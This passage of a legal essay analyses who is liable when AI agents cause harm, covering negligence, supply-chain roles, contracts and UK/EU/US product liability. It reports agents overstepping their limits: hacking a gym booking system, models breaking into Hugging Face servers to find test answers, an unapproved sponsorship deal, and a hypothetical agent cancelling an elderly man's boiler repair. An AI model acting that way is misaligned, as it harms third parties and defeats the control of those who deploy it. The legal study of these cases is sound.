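If the company had skipped the check, all ten victims might recover damages. The check would have prevented six harms in ten, so each victim could argue that it would probably have prevented theirs. The company could then owe £500,000, even though four of the ten would have suffered the loss anyway. Installing the check would save it up to £500,000 a month in damages at a cost of £100,000, which is a strong incentive to be careful. Once it has taken that care, however, it would owe the remaining four victims nothing in negligence.

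Herbosch considers it undesirable to leave such losses with the victims, because they generally cannot prevent them. The people in this example did not choose the agent, set its permissions or decide that staff review was too expensive. Herbosch would normally put the cost on developers and deployers, and spread it across society where the public shares widely in the system's benefits.

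## What developers, maintainers and operators can each be held to

Herbosch suggests charging "developers and deployers" for such losses, but that leaves open which of them should pay. In Australia, a user wanted a place in a fully booked gym class, and their AI agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone else to make room. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) uses the story to make the point that several parties, from the model's maker to the user, can share responsibility for what an agent does. The person removed from the class will probably not sue, but someone who lost a hospital appointment the same way might, and would need to know which of these parties to sue.

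The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sorts participants into data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Whittaker reports that the taskforce borrowed this scheme from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The scheme has no separate category for those who maintain a system after its release, although maintenance raises its own problem. One firm can fill several roles, as OpenAI did in July when it ran models it had built.

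### Model developers

The maker of a foundation model chooses its training data, its safeguards and the tests it must pass before release. If the model runs on the maker's own servers, the maker can also watch how customers use it and cut them off. But the maker often doesn't know what a particular customer will build.

According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. Such a model has so many uses that a victim may struggle to show that any particular one was foreseeable. Suppose a farm connects a general chat model to its sluice gates, and the model floods a neighbour's barn. The farm chose that use and should have tested it first. "Insufficiently tested" makes sense if it refers to testing by the customer. If it also covered tests that the developer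 carelessly skipped, it would excuse the developer's own fault, which the Taskforce can hardly have meant.

Foreseeable uses are different. Deka Chambers cites *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case still pending in July 2026, in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide and that OpenAI owed a duty to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed the user to crisis resources more than a hundred times. Whatever the outcome, it was foreseeable that distressed people would confide in a chatbot.

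The argument from generality is also weaker when the harm comes from the model's own tendencies. If a model tends to bypass any restriction that keeps it from finishing a task, it may do so while booking flights, writing code or running sluice gates, so its developer can foresee the conduct without foreseeing the use. This foreseeability matters because the Taskforce also thinks that a developer "and/or" deployer is highly likely to be liable for autonomous acts of a foreseeable kind, although "and/or" leaves open whether one or both would be liable.

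Developers cannot fully inspect what a model has learned. Deka Chambers reports the Taskforce's suggestion that courts deciding on breach will look instead at the data that went into the system and at how its makers tested its outputs. A claimant would therefore want the test records, which could show whether the developer looked for the behaviour at issue and what it did if it found any.

### Knives and scrap ships

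A developer has a better defence when a criminal deliberately misuses its model. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) says the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who presumably knows that some customers will stab people but is not generally liable when one does. The criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation.

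As an exception, English law can hold a person who created the "source of danger" liable for someone else's wrongdoing. The Taskforce considers it "not impossible" that this could apply to a developer who releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that it can do certain kinds of harm if misused. It expects such cases to be rare, and thinks the facts would have to be more extreme for more general-purpose systems. Pinsent Masons reports a further exception, for a developer or deployer who could have stopped the misuse and should have intervened.

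A&O Shearman doubts the knife comparison because the consequences of misusing an AI model can be far more serious and widespread. Someone with a knife can attack only the people within reach, while one model that finds software flaws could help thousands of attackers at once.

The comparison is also weak because a knife maker cannot take a knife back on learning that its owner is dangerous, while a company that hosts its own model can read a user's requests and close the account. The exception for people with the power to prevent misuse could therefore apply to such a company quite often. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, is closer to the knife maker, though it chose to give up that control.

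Sellers of dangerous things sometimes face claims of this kind. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), which A&O Shearman cites, a shipbroker had sold a ship for scrap knowing that it would probably go to Bangladesh's breaking yards, where working practices are dangerous. The Court of Appeal held it arguable that the broker had created a source of danger. A developer that supplied a hacking model to a customer it knew to be a fraudster would resemble the broker more than the knife maker. But the broker knew roughly who would be in danger, the workers in those yards, and A&O Shearman notes that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty owed to an indeterminate class of people. Most established developers could also point to extensive safeguards as evidence of reasonable care.

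### The developer who knows most

The company that knows most about a model may therefore be the hardest for an injured stranger to sue. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, argued that providers know how they tested a system and what data they trained it on, but may not share this information with operators. It wants providers to bear more of the liability when they don't share it.

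*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for model developers. In English law, this seems right for unexpected uses, where a claim may fail at the first step because the developer owed the claimant no duty. It seems less right where the developer's own tests revealed a dangerous tendency, because the developer's files then contain evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

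American politicians are arguing over the same gap. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, and that experts warn existing US law may not cover rogue agents. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a "CLAIM Act" in October 2026 that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

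More lawsuits could discourage developers from testing their systems, if the test results are the best evidence against them. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law in this area, still calls liability after the event "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" when it is the only means of governing frontier AI. Because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks, he wants regulation before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

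### Application developers

An application developer turns a model into a product with a specific purpose. It decides which tools the system can use, what the user sees and which actions need approval. Because the product's purpose is narrower than the model's, the likely harms are easier to list. Whittaker reports that the Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harms.

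The Taskforce gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, that radiologists would find them difficult to detect and that they would cause harm. Any radiologist will notice if the tool labels a left lung as a right lung, so that mistake doesn't meet the second condition. But if the tool marks a scan as clear when there is a small tumour behind the collarbone, the radiologist may have no reason to look again, so only the developer can prevent the harm.

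Deka Chambers notes that the Taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held a breast implant manufacturer liable for failing to warn surgeons adequately about the risk of rupture. A supplier can often rely on a professional to protect the patient, but only if it has told the professional what it knows. A label saying "AI can make mistakes" would not help our radiologist much. If the supplier warned her that the tool misses a fifth of small tumours behind the collarbone, she could check that spot herself.

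Users sometimes ignore good warnings. Mishcon de Reya gives the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing that it has serious hazards another route would avoid. If the driver is hurt, a court would probably reduce the damages for contributory negligence, meaning the claimant's own fault. This defence can't defeat the whole claim, and it is little use against a bystander who never used the system.

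### Maintainers

The law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from harm they did not cause, so a maintainer's duty to fix a dangerous system usually has to arise from something the maintainer has done. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a court may more readily find that an application developer, or another firm in the chain, has taken on a duty of care if that firm has already issued updates to deal with risks of harm.

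In *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), a Seychelles company claimed that it had lost valuable bitcoin in a hack and sued the developers who looked after the bitcoin software. It argued that they owed it fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that people owe when they are entrusted with another's affairs. According to SCL's *Court of Appeal upholds appeal regarding fiduciary duties of developers* (2023), Tulip said these duties included writing a patch to protect its assets from the thieves. The High Court threw the claim out without a trial.

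The Court of Appeal revived the claim. The developers arguably had "positive" control over the software, because they changed the code when they found bugs. Cleary Gottlieb's *Cryptoasset Network Software Developers May Owe Fiduciary Duties to Token Holders* (2023) adds that a fiduciary duty might in some circumstances require developers to issue a patch that moved an owner's assets to safety. But the court decided only that the duty was arguable. Wyatt and Whitehouse (2023) explain in *Court of Appeal finds that Bitcoin's developers may owe fiduciary duties* that whether the developers owed it would depend on the facts established at trial.

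The Tulip case is weak support for a general duty on people who maintain AI systems. Tulip said that its property was inside the software and that whoever controlled the code had power over it. But a stranger harmed by an AI agent has entrusted nothing to the agent's maintainer.

The idea also worries software developers, because if fixing bugs creates a duty, the safest course may be never to fix any. New Law Journal (2023) reported lawyers' warnings that developers could face billion-dollar claims from owners they had never dealt with, which would be a major deterrent to open-source coding. A&O Shearman sees the same incentive for AI developers to withhold updates but expects other considerations to outweigh it. If a court found a duty, withholding an update could itself breach it. Withholding one would also make harm, and therefore a claim, more likely.

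That answer works for a company that would owe a duty anyway, such as one with paying customers, but not for a volunteer who maintains a free add-on that lets agents send email. If she never touches the code again, she may owe nobody anything, even if her bug hurts many people. Courts could reduce the problem by basing a maintainer's duty on what they have taken on. If the volunteer releases a fix, she should take care that it doesn't make matters worse, but releasing it would not commit her to fixing everything else. A company that has told customers to rely on its security updates has taken on more, and might be careless if it ignored reports of a dangerous fault, installed a new model without repeating its tests, or quietly stopped the updates.

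### Operators

The operator chooses the system's task, gives it passwords and decides whether a person checks its work. The operator is also usually best placed to switch the system off. Deka Chambers expects courts to ask which AI the operator deployed and tested, whether the operator took reasonable steps to select it, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Guidance from professional bodies will help set the standard, and Mishcon de Reya notes that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has already published some.

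A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce considers professionals likely to breach their duty if they skip due diligence on a new or untested product, and likely to be negligent if they don't oversee its outputs. A professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI. If a competent radiologist would have used a tool that could have detected a patient's cancer, one who relied on her eyes alone might be liable. So a hospital can't protect itself by avoiding the technology, and needs some evidence of how the tool compares with its staff.

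Human oversight can easily become a formality. A clerk who approves 600 agent actions an hour has six seconds for each. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* argues that the law should focus less on whether a human is nominally in the loop and more on who delegated authority to the system. On this view, an organisation that lets an agent act without prior human review would take on duties by doing so, and should set the limits of the agent's authority in advance. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that US federal security agencies have signalled that they expect companies to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do. Such guidance doesn't create a right to sue, but a claimant's lawyer would cite it.

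Supervision also has to include the means to intervene. Goldman's duty to put out the fire depended on his being able to do so, but if nobody on the night shift knew how to stop an agent, a court would probably treat that as a separate failure by the operator rather than as a defence.

### The hospital that did everything right

In a few relationships, taking reasonable care is not enough to avoid liability. Suppose an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The Taskforce says the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to protect the patient, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it took on. The trust owes a non-delegable duty, so it can't defend itself by blaming the supplier. Employers owe a similar duty to provide a safe system of work.

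Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out that non-delegable duties are rare. The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a pupil who suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. As they summarise the rule, an organisation that outsources an integral part of its functions remains liable for harm caused by the contractor's *negligence* in performing it.

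Under that condition, *Woodland* covers the patient if the tool's developer was careless. If the developer was as careful as the trust and the tool still missed the tumour, no contractor has been negligent, and on a strict reading the patient loses. The Taskforce's wording seems more generous. As Mishcon de Reya describes it, the party that owes the duty is likely to be liable where an AI causes the harm that party had to protect against. A court could reach that result by judging the tool's reading as it would judge a radiologist's, so that the hospital has failed to provide competent diagnosis if a competent human would not have missed the tumour. No English court has yet done this, though Ayres and Balkin's objective standards support it.

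A trust that pays the patient can claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 if it can show that the developer was also liable to the patient. This leaves the argument about who made the mistake to the trust, which has more money and better access to the supplier than the patient does.

### How contracts move the loss

Contracts will usually determine who bears a loss within the supply chain. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes a hypothetical retailer whose AI forecasting system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a best-selling product. The retailer loses millions in sales and wants to recover the loss from the firm that supplied the application or the one that developed the model.

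Suppose a retailer loses £3 million, and both its application supplier and the model developer broke their contracts. The supplier has capped its liability to the retailer at £1 million, and the developer's standard terms cap its liability to the supplier at £50,000. The retailer recovers £1 million and bears the other £2 million. The supplier recovers £50,000 and bears £950,000, even if the model caused the whole problem. A&O Shearman calls firms in the supplier's position the "squeezed middle", because their customers can negotiate for a high cap while the developer may not give them matching protection. Whittaker notes that parties are free to allocate risk as they see fit, but that how negotiations work in practice is a different issue.

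These terms bind only the firms that agreed to them. A third party harmed by the system can sue in negligence regardless of the liability caps, though the caps may determine which firm ultimately pays.

### Yao's division between user and developer

All this sorts people by their place in the supply chain. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, looks instead at how the user and the agent were working together when the harmful step occurred. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom people act together when their plans interlock and each responds to the other. Yao doesn't claim that AI agents do this, only that they imitate it well enough for users to trust them like partners. It is an American proposal that no court has tested:

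| How they were working | Closest existing rule | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the user controls every step | Defective products and missing warnings | The developer, if the tool was defective |
| Collaborative planning: the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
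| Collaborative planning: the agent advises and a human acts | A professional relying on a consultant | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty, the human if they ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | An employee on a "frolic", meaning off on business of their own | The developer, under strict product liability |

To classify a harmful step, a court would read the agent's log to see whether a human had set an overall goal and whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the step. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions and whether the agent did something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation.

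Yao's main example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats this as collaborative planning, because the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. Heyneman had not approved the sponsorship, so the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

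Yao's rule would not class the July intrusion as drift, although newspapers called the models rogue. The models entered Hugging Face's servers to find the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them, so a chain of steps connects their goal to the break-in. The classification made no difference there because OpenAI was both user and developer. It would matter in the Australian gym case, where the hack was a means to the user's goal and the user would have a good argument that the developer should pay.

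I think the contractor comparison is the weakest part. If my builder damages a neighbour's wall, the neighbour can sue the builder. An agent can't be sued, so the comparison explains why the user might escape liability but not why the developer should take the builder's place. Yao answers that the developer gave the contractor dangerous tools and failed to restrain it, but that has to be proved, and a developer that restrained it sensibly might also escape liability. The rule also favours users who give vague instructions, because the less they specify, the less they control how the agent does the work. Yao partly corrects for this by reducing protection for users who knowingly grant blanket authority. The framework also often treats the model's maker and the application's maker as a single "developer", which leaves those squeezed in the middle no better off.

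The practical proposals don't depend on comparing AI outputs to natural events. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, a careful developer would design an agent to ask the user before high-risk actions, give a confidence level with its advice, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A judge can tell whether a product has a confirmation step without understanding neural networks. Yao concedes that users may get used to clicking "approve", and if they all do so automatically, the step would be very weak evidence that anyone took care.

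### One cancelled boiler repair

Suppose an English letting agency arranges repairs using an AI agent that it bought from a software company, which built the agent on a large laboratory's model. One Friday in January, the agency tells the agent to get a heating engineer to a flat that day. The engineer's online diary is full, so the agent exploits a flaw in the booking site to cancel an elderly man's boiler repair and take his slot. The man spends a freezing weekend without heating, falls ill and goes to hospital. His losses come to £60,000.

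He is not the agency's tenant, so it owes him no non-delegable duty and he has to show that it was careless. That may be difficult, because its staff saw only a message saying that an engineer would arrive at three o'clock. His case would be much stronger if another engineer had complained in December about a booking that disappeared without explanation, and the agency had done nothing.

The software company is a better target for a claim. Suppose its own tests had shown that the agent sometimes got round pages marked "fully booked". The company would then have known of an error that customers would struggle to detect, and it could have blocked the agent from altering other people's bookings. It might reply that a cancelled appointment normally causes annoyance, not hospital treatment. But when an agent books heating repairs in winter, there is a fairly obvious risk that a cancellation will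 leave somebody without heating.

His case against the laboratory should focus on whether it knew before release that its model broke into systems to finish ordinary tasks, rather than on letting agencies, which it may never have considered. Even then, he would have to persuade a court that the laboratory owed a duty to anyone, anywhere, whom the model might hurt.

If the laboratory released a more persistent version of the model in December, and the software company switched its customers to it without repeating its tests, the company was careless as a maintainer even if the product it originally sold was sound.

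Suppose the court holds the software company and the agency liable, and assigns two-thirds of the responsibility to the company. In England their liability would be joint and several, so the claimant could collect the full £60,000 from either. If he collects from the company, it can reclaim £20,000 from the agency. If he collects from the agency, it should be able to reclaim £40,000 from the company. But if their contract validly caps such claims at the annual fee of £2,000, the agency bears £58,000 of the loss, even though the mistake was mostly the company's. Under Yao's approach, the agency might owe nothing, because it only set the goal.

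If everyone had tested properly and seen no sign of this behaviour, he would probably recover nothing. Apart from the narrow rules on defective products, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" when nobody is at fault, according to the Taskforce, as quoted by Freshfields. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's harsher view that the law in England and Wales provides "no meaningful protection" against harms caused by AI assistants. That is too strong if the software company had the test results and he can afford to sue and can obtain them.

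Responsibility would be harder still to assign if the booking site also ran on an agent, and the first agent had told it that the old man no longer needed his repair. Without a record of what each agent did, he would know only that his engineer never came. Solicitors Journal warns that agents further down a chain may treat an earlier error as fact and act on it before any human reviews what happened. Srinivasan (2026) objects that the usual picture of one developer, one deployer and one user doesn't fit agents from several firms working together, and wants policymakers to require systems for tracing who did what before courts have to improvise.

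## Liability for defective software without proof of carelessness

An AI agent cancelled the elderly man's boiler repair, and he would probably recover nothing if everyone behind the agent had been careful. If the boiler had exploded, he could have sued its manufacturer without proving carelessness. He would only have had to prove that the boiler was defective and that the defect injured him. Lawyers call this product liability, and it is the strict liability rule that people harmed by AI are most likely to be able to use.

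In Great Britain the rule comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented a 1985 European directive. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the Act was meant to make it easier for people to get compensation where the other side may know far more about how the product works. A manufacturer can also insure against accidents and add the cost to the price of every unit, which an injured customer cannot do.

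If the makers of the household robot that injured an infant took every precaution, the family has no claim in negligence. But they have a good claim under the Act, because the robot is a physical product and people are entitled to expect that a cleaning robot won't injure a baby. The makers' safety tests show only that they were careful, which is not a defence under the Act. The makers' one serious remaining defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect.

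### Calling an output a defect

A product is defective under the Act if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. American lawyers divide defects into three kinds. A kettle has a manufacturing defect if it left the factory with a cracked insulator that the other kettles don't have. It has a design defect if every kettle of that model has a lid that falls off during pouring. It has a warning defect if filling it past a certain line makes it unsafe and nobody told the buyer.

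Manufacturing defects are the simplest, because a court can compare the defective product with its plans. For a design defect, many American states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. That is close to asking whether the designers were careless, even though the liability is called "strict".

Suppose a robotic lawnmower mistakes a sunbather's hand for a fallen branch and injures it. The camera works, and the software is identical to the copy in 50,000 other mowers, so nothing went wrong in manufacturing. The output can't be checked against a specification either, because nobody specified what the neural network should do with a hand at that angle. To prove a design defect, the sunbather's expert might suggest training the network on more pictures of hands, but would struggle to show that this would have changed that output.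 The expert would do better to propose a touch sensor that stops the blades, because a court can assess that without understanding the network.

Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reports the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc's argument that courts designed the tests of defectiveness for products with static conditions, while AI products exhibit "behavior". Negligence law sets standards of behaviour for people and companies, but the law has none for products.

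A harmful output doesn't prove a defect, either. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), patients sued over metal hip replacements that shed tiny particles, which injured some of them. All such hips shed some particles. The English High Court held that this tendency was not in itself a defect, and that the patients had to show the hip was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

The same reasoning could defeat the claims of some people harmed by AI that performs well. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with tumours, a diagnostic tool misses 30 and competent radiologists would miss 80. The tool's makers would argue that nobody is entitled to expect better than that, and the 30 patients might all lose their claims. The mower's makers could not argue this as easily, because people expect a garden machine not to injure their hands.

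### The pump and the app

In Britain the victim's first problem is often showing that there was a product. The 1987 Act applies to physical products, as Pinsent Masons explains, so it covers AI built into a car or a robot but generally not software supplied on its own.

Oddly, a patient's claim can depend on whether the software came inside a device or as a download. Suppose two diabetic patients use the same program to calculate their insulin doses, one in a pump and the other as a download on a phone. The program makes the same mistake for both, and both end up in hospital. The patient with the pump can sue its manufacturer under the Act, but the one who downloaded the program probably has to prove that somebody was careless.

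According to the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Act is "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. It provisionally proposes to define "product" to include software and AI systems, however a customer receives them, and the design features of social media platforms. The proposals would also let victims claim for destroyed or corrupted data. In some cases, courts would presume a defect unless the manufacturer proved otherwise, and a "risk-sharing mechanism" would apply where the evidence is exceptionally difficult. The existing defences would stay, with some updates.

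None of this is law yet. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then still have to legislate. The government has separately promised to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026).

CMS's *Product Liability reform* notes that Northern Ireland is to implement the EU's new rules by 9 December 2026. A patient in Belfast may therefore soon have a claim over a downloaded app that a patient in Liverpool lacks.

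### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains those rules and replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The app's user would therefore have the same kind of claim as the pump's user.

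A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. A model inside a larger product is a component, and its maker is also liable if the model is defective. The man with the boiler would therefore no longer have to persuade a court that the laboratory owed a duty to anyone its model might hurt, which was the hardest part of a claim against it. The laboratory could still avoid liability by proving that the defect came from how the software company designed the finished product. If both companies were liable, the man could collect his whole loss from either, and no contract between them could reduce what they owed him.

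Under Article 7, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to learn after release. The preamble goes further and says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This rejects the excuse offered by the designers of Ryan Calo's hybrid car, that the car had taught itself to run its engine in the garage. But preambles guide judges without binding them, and the family would still have to prove that the car was defective.

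A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from software under its control, or from the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe. A product stays under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. A company therefore can't protect itself by no longer updating its code, which negligence law gave maintainers a worrying incentive to do. The European Union did not create a duty to issue updates, but a manufacturer that issues none may be liable for the resulting harm. If the customer ignored an update that would have prevented the harm, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

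Someone other than the original manufacturer also counts as a manufacturer if they make a "substantial modification" to a product and then supply it. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must increase the danger. Retraining a customer-service model to give dosage advice would probably meet this test, but changing only its tone of voice would not. An AI system can also substantially modify itself by continuing to learn, and it then counts as a new product from that moment. A model that went on sale in November 2026 could come under the new rules in this way.

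The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover the volunteer who maintains a free email add-on. If a company builds her add-on into a product and her bug hurts someone, the company is liable and she isn't. Businesses that give their models away may still be covered, because supplying a product free of charge can be a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does taking personal data for most purposes. Courts will have to decide whether the exception protects a company that publishes its model's weights for free but hopes to sell hosting or advice to the people who use them.

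### What the victim has to prove

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For software, this could have made the new rights nearly useless. If a diagnostic tool misread a patient's scan, for example, the patient would have to prove a defect in a system that three firms had each worked on. The Directive therefore also changes how a victim can prove a case.

The patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. It can require the defendant to explain technical material in a form the patient can understand, and it can limit who sees trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective.

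The court also presumes a defect if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which includes lacking legally required logging equipment, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the patient has established a defect and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

If the case is still so complex that the patient faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but has to produce the evidence to do so.

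The patient also doesn't need to work out which of the three firms made the mistake. The maker of the finished tool is liable for defective components it built in, and can argue with its suppliers afterwards.

The last presumption is valuable in countries where judges normally demand a high degree of probability. In England, a civil claimant need only show that something is more likely than not, so a similar rule there would change little unless "likely" meant something less than that. None of the presumptions helps people who never learn that an AI system was involved.

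### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is the closest product law comes to excusing a manufacturer as if its product's behaviour had been an unforeseeable natural event.

The defence is narrower than the one that succeeded in *Nichols v Marsland*, where the owner of the ornamental lakes won because nobody could reasonably have anticipated so great a flood. A manufacturer is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, whatever it knew itself. When the EU's highest court considered the British version of the defence in 1997, one of its advisers gave research published only in Chinese by a scholar in Manchuria as an example of what European manufacturers could hardly be expected to find.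 AI researchers mostly post their papers in English on the internet, so few AI companies will be able to say that research on a known failure was inaccessible.

The question is also whether the defect could have been discovered, not whether a reasonable company would have looked hard enough to find it. Suppose the lawnmower mistakes a hand for a branch about once in 10 million hours of mowing. Testing it for 100,000 hours would give the makers roughly a 1% chance of seeing the problem, and that might well be reasonable care. But if a realistic simulator was available, 50 million simulated hours would almost certainly have revealed the fault. On this reading, the makers would be liable for the defective product even though they were not negligent.

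The most useful English precedent is *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), in which patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could show which bags were infected. The blood authorities argued in their defence that the defect in any particular bag had been undiscoverable. The judge held that this defence protects manufacturers only against unknown risks, so it was no longer available once the risk was known, even if nobody could identify the infected bags. Later judges have criticised how he decided what counts as a defect, but his reasoning about the defence also applies to AI. Image recognition is known to make mistakes, even though nobody can say in advance which image will cause one, so the makers of the household robot would probably fail if they relied on this defence.

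Developers can reasonably reply that hepatitis in donated blood was a specific danger, while "AI systems sometimes do unexpected things" describes almost anything. If such vague knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, it would never apply to AI, yet lawmakers kept it. The parties will therefore argue about how to describe the defect, much as they argue over foreseeability in negligence. The defence might succeed if the defect is one particular behaviour that no one had ever seen, but if the defect is that the makers released a product with too much freedom to develop dangerous behaviour, they knew about that at release. The preamble's passage about unexpected behaviour favours the second description.

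The defence may also become harder for developers to use over time. It depends on what was knowable when the product went on sale "or" while it was under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer might argue that the "or" lets it choose the earlier date. The preamble doesn't settle the point, because one passage mentions only the period of control and another mentions both. The later date seems to fit the Directive better, since manufacturers stay responsible for defects that arise in software they still control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps control of it. If the later date counts, that developer can no longer call a new kind of failure undiscoverable once somebody has published it. A toymaker that sold a talking bear years earlier and can't update it could perhaps still do so. Freshfields notes that the Law Commission is considering whether to amend the British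 defence for products that manufacturers can update repeatedly.

European Union member states may exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. They can keep existing laws that hold manufacturers liable for such defects if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely under the old directive. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of product and justify it in the public interest. Those conditions do not obviously prevent a state from choosing a category such as autonomous vehicles.

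### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive takes effect through national legislation, and at least one country is late. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Austria's consultation on a draft law closed on 12 November, and five days before the Directive's deadline the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. An injured Austrian generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as its wording allowed, and if that failed, the victim might have to sue the state for the delay.

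In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence and other fault easier to prove. A claimant who showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced the AI's output, could have asked the court to presume the causal link. The directive could have helped people whose losses product liability excludes, such as job applicants rejected by a discriminatory system. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, as Jahangir notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

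The withdrawal left a gap in the rules on proof, but probably not in no-fault liability, because the withdrawn rules would still have required the claimant to show that somebody was at fault. Interest in the idea returned after the incidents of summer 2026. Jahangir and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps, including who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving liability rules. A Green member arguing for them said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

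### American courts and the product question

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and judges decide case by case, and inconsistently, whether software is a product. Legal Theory Blog reports Duffourc's example of an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another.

American courts have long separated products from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished earlier cases in which courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because they were technical tools, more like a compass than a book. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms from photographs resembles the book in conveying information and the charts in being a technical tool.

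*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot app is a product. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

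That distinction is workable when the complaint is about a missing age check, but it is much harder to apply when the complaint is about what the chatbot wrote, because the words are both an expression and the product's behaviour. EU law has the same difficulty. Information is not a product under the new Directive, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not defective for printing dangerously wrong advice about applying horseradish to the skin. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would blame the information and the injured user would blame the software. The user seems to have the better argument, since the software composed the advice, but the court has not settled the question.

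*Garcia* will not settle it in America. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

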